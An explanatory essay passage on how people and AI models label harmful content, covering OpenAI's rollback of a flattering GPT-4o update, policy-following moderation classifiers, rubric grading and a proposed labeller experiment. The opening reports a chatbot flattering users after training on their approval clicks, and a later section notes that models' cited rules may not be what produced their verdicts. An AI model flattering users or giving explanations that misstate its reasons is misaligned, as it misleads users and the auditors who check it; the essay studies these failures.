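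A few testers had a bad feeling about the update, but they didn't identify the problem as flattery. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None of the tests that OpenAI ran before launches measured flattery. The update had good results, and the company had to decide whether to hold it back because of the testers' feeling. It went ahead and began the rollout on a Thursday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

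OpenAI later called the launch a mistake. It said it would test for flattery before future launches and give more weight to what its testers noticed. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence was qualitative and user tests looked good.

This is one case, and we know about it because the testers turned out to be right. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers had felt uneasy about all of them, their unease about this one would have been weak evidence of a problem. To find out how well such feelings predict problems, OpenAI could ask each tester to record how worried she is before seeing any test results, then compare her record with what happens after each launch.

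The users' approval was also a first impression, since clicking a thumbs-up takes no longer than noticing that a model seems off. OpenAI had started to reward the model for these clicks during training, and it thinks this probably made the flattery worse. It counted the users' first impressions but not the testers'. The testers had the advantage of knowing OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, which discourages flattery. They may have been applying criteria they had learnt too well to need to look up.

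### Reasons that someone else can check

A supervisor can't do much to check a labeller's feeling that a message is cruel. If she says that it breaks rule 4, he can read the rule and may find that she overlooked an exception for quotations, or that whoever wrote the rule forgot to include one. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that labellers who work from guidelines rarely record which ones they used, and proposes that they do so for every item. An employer who later changed rule 4 would then know which labels to check again.

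Some AI systems now work from written rules as well. A traditional classifier learns only from labelled examples and never receives the policy it enforces. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models that receive the policy along with each item and produce a verdict and a written explanation. A developer can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI released a set of ready-made policies for use with such models in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

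OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the two models had to apply several policies at once, and an item counted as correct only if every verdict matched the reference labels. The larger model got 46.3% of items right and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for a version of GPT-5. These scores are fairly good for such a hard test. If there had been ten policies and the mistakes were unrelated, 46.3% would mean that the larger model was right about 93% of the time on each. But OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than a model that reasons from the policy. Training on examples seems to teach a classifier things that the written policy leaves out.

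Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, directly compared rules with examples. They labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, including 1,000 chosen at random. Of those 1,000, 27 were harmful. On the random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 when given Bluesky's policy and detailed rules, and 0.59 when given past decisions to imitate. Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22. (The score, known as F1, is 1 if a system flags every harmful post and no harmless ones.) With the rules, Gemini found about 18 of the 27 harmful posts and wrongly flagged about 15 others. Using examples took about three times as much time and money as using rules.

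Models given only short descriptions of each kind of harm flagged far too many posts, and adding detailed rules roughly halved the number. Short definitions also did little to help Röttger's third group.

Majumdar and colleagues also had models cite the rules that supported their verdicts. Two of the models tended to cite the same rules when they agreed about a post (the correlation between how often each model cited each rule was 0.82), and less so when they disagreed (0.58). In disputes over whether a post was rude, one model more often cited the definition of rudeness and the other the exceptions to it. Bluesky could settle many of these disputes by clarifying the exceptions, but it wouldn't know to do so if each model had answered only "rude" or "not rude".

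But the rule a model cites may not be what produced its verdict. OpenAI warns that its models' explanations can include invented content that doesn't match the policy. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, found that writing out reasons didn't consistently improve the accuracy of a smaller model from NVIDIA. It scored 0.85 on user-supplied policies with or without written reasons. *LPG* (2026) describes a system whose shorter output gives a verdict and the numbers of any rules the item breaks. An auditor could test any of these systems by deleting the cited rule and running the item again. If the verdict stays the same and no other rule covers the item, the cited rule probably wasn't the reason for it.

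Rubrics apply the same approach to chatbots' answers. A rubric is a list of criteria. A grader, either a person or another model, scores each one separately and then adds up the scores. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should leave her job to sell candles. The rubric might award one point each for answering the question, getting the costs right, mentioning the risks and being friendly. If an answer gets the costs wrong, the developer can see where it lost a point.

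### What nobody wrote down

An answer could earn all four points and still call the woman a visionary whose doubters are jealous. The rubric would not penalize the flattery because its author hadn't thought of it, and might even give it points for friendliness. A tester reading the answer without a rubric might notice at once that something was wrong.

Wang and colleagues found similar gaps in their study of generated pictures. One picture upset a rater because a boy seemed to be playing on the wrong side of some railings, a concern that none of the named categories covered. Other raters worried about a child who might fall. Raters mentioned fear more than any other emotion, 233 times in all, often about pictures that weren't considered harmful.

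An employer can add a box to the labelling form for "something is wrong here that the rules don't cover" and ask for a sentence of explanation. If thirty labellers use it in a month to complain about children in danger, the rules probably need an addition. Labellers will also complain about badly drawn faces, so someone still has to decide which complaints are about harm.

A written rule isn't always enough, as OpenAI found with flattery. Someone also has to turn the rule into a test whose results can stop a launch.

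### When people check the machine

Developers who label a large dataset automatically often have people check a sample. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues did this in *ShieldCLIP* (2026) for a dataset of about 195,000 generated captions and matching images. A language model labelled each caption safe or unsafe. Two classifiers checked each image, one for nudity and one for a broader range of disturbing content, and the image was labelled unsafe if either flagged it. Twenty people then checked 1,000 of the pairs, and three judged each pair. The automatic labels matched the majority judgement for 86% of the captions and 81% of the images.

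These figures are for the sample, which contained equal numbers of each combination of safe and unsafe captions and images, so about half of its captions were labelled unsafe, compared with 83% in the full dataset. If people agreed with 95% of the "unsafe" labels on captions and 77% of the "safe" ones, agreement would average 86% in the sample but 92% in the full dataset. If those two rates were swapped, agreement in the full dataset would be only 80%.

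A bigger problem is that people and classifiers may make the same mistakes. Poppi and colleagues mention that a harmless caption about an operating room can produce a disturbing picture of surgery. A classifier might label the picture unsafe because of the blood, and three people who dislike the sight of blood might do the same.

If the people and the classifiers gave the same wrong answer for 100 of the 1,000 images, both would have been right about 710 of the 810 on which they agreed. They disagreed on the other 190, and since there are only two possible answers, one side must have been right each time. If it was always the people, they were right about 90% of all the images and the classifiers about 71%. If it was always the classifiers, these figures are reversed. The 81% agreement is consistent with both possibilities and everything in between.

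The check shows that the automatic labels are a reasonable substitute for the opinions of people like these twenty. That may be enough for a developer who wants to know which pictures would upset viewers, but it doesn't show that the pictures are harmful. Adding more labellers with the same dislike of blood wouldn't help establish that, but asking people who are used to blood, such as surgeons, might.

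### A test that a labelling team could run

A team can find out what its labellers respond to by having them label pairs of messages. Some pairs should differ only in a surface cue, such as a swear word added before "brilliant" in "You're brilliant, thank you". Others should differ only in harm. "If you go to your sister's this weekend, I'll look after the dog" is an offer, but changing "look after" to "get rid of" makes it a threat, and neither version contains a rude word.

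Some pairs should use the same message in different contexts. "I've told everyone at work about the baby" is friendly after "We can finally share the news" but a betrayal after "Please keep this to yourself". To test for deception, the team could reuse the letting agency's claim about the boiler. In one version, the sender's log would record the engineer's visit, and in the other it would record no visit. A matching cue pair would contain the same true claim, stated fluently in one version and hesitantly in the other.

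Half of the labellers would see each message just long enough to read it once, then have two seconds to answer. The other half could take as long as they liked. Within each half, some labellers would get the context and others only the message. Those with the context should read it at their own pace beforehand, or the time limit would mainly test how fast they read.

Each pair then has eight versions (two messages, two time limits, and with or without context), and no labeller should see more than one of them. With 200 pairs and 80 labellers, each person would label 200 items and ten people would label each version.

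If the swear word leads to more "cruel" labels at a glance but not when labellers have unlimited time, the extra time lets them correct a misleading first impression and is worth paying for. If the swear word has the same effect in both cases, giving the same labellers more time is a waste, and the employer should try a written rule about swearing instead. If labellers notice the threat to the dog as often at a glance as with unlimited time, a quick answer is enough for messages like that one. If they still call the remark about the baby friendly after reading "Please keep this to yourself", they are judging it by its wording and ignoring what they know.

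The identical messages also provide a check on the test. Labellers who aren't shown the context can't tell the two versions apart, so any large difference between their answers to the two versions must come from a fault in the experiment.

The table shows one set of results a team might get, using invented figures. Each figure is the percentage-point rise in the share of labellers who answer "cruel" or "deceptive" when the team adds the cue or the harm.

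| What labellers had | Swear word added | Cruelty added | Hesitation added | Deception added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A glance, message only | 30 | 20 | 25 | 0 |
| A glance, with context | 20 | 55 | 20 | 15 |
| Unlimited time, message only | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Unlimited time, with context | 5 | 70 | 5 | 60 |

Here, knowing the context helps people notice cruelty more than extra time does. People who know the context notice most cruelty at a glance, but need longer to stop reacting to swear words. These results would support showing the labeller the conversation first and recording her immediate answer before she consults any rules, in case the rules change what she notices. She would then write down what makes the message cruel and which rule it breaks.

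A second labeller, who hasn't seen the first one's answer, should check any message where the first labeller's impression conflicts with the rules, and any message with the cues that misled people in the test. If a message seemed cruel to the first labeller but she found no rule against it, the rules may have a gap. If a rule applied but the message didn't seem cruel to her, she may have missed something, or the rule may be too broad. Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 procedure with some of these steps, in which raters justified their scores in writing and arbitrators reviewed disagreements.

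For deception, the invented results give almost no support to first impressions. Without the log, labellers respond only to hesitation, however long they take, and even with it they need time to compare the claim with the record. Real results would probably be similar, since people who judge lies from the statement and the speaker do little better than chance. The team might use first impressions to decide which messages to investigate first, but only if its own test showed they were better than picking at random.

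The labeller should write down what the sender claimed, what the record shows, and any evidence that the sender knew the claim was false. If she has no such evidence, she can still use the label "false, and likely to mislead". A colleague could help more by finding out whether the sender had opened the log than by rereading the message.

The team should repeat the whole test with new pairs every few months, because labellers' standards may drift as the mix of messages changes. The team should also repeat it whenever they start labelling a new kind of material, because people who can recognise a cruel text message at a glance may be much worse at recognising a cruel photograph.
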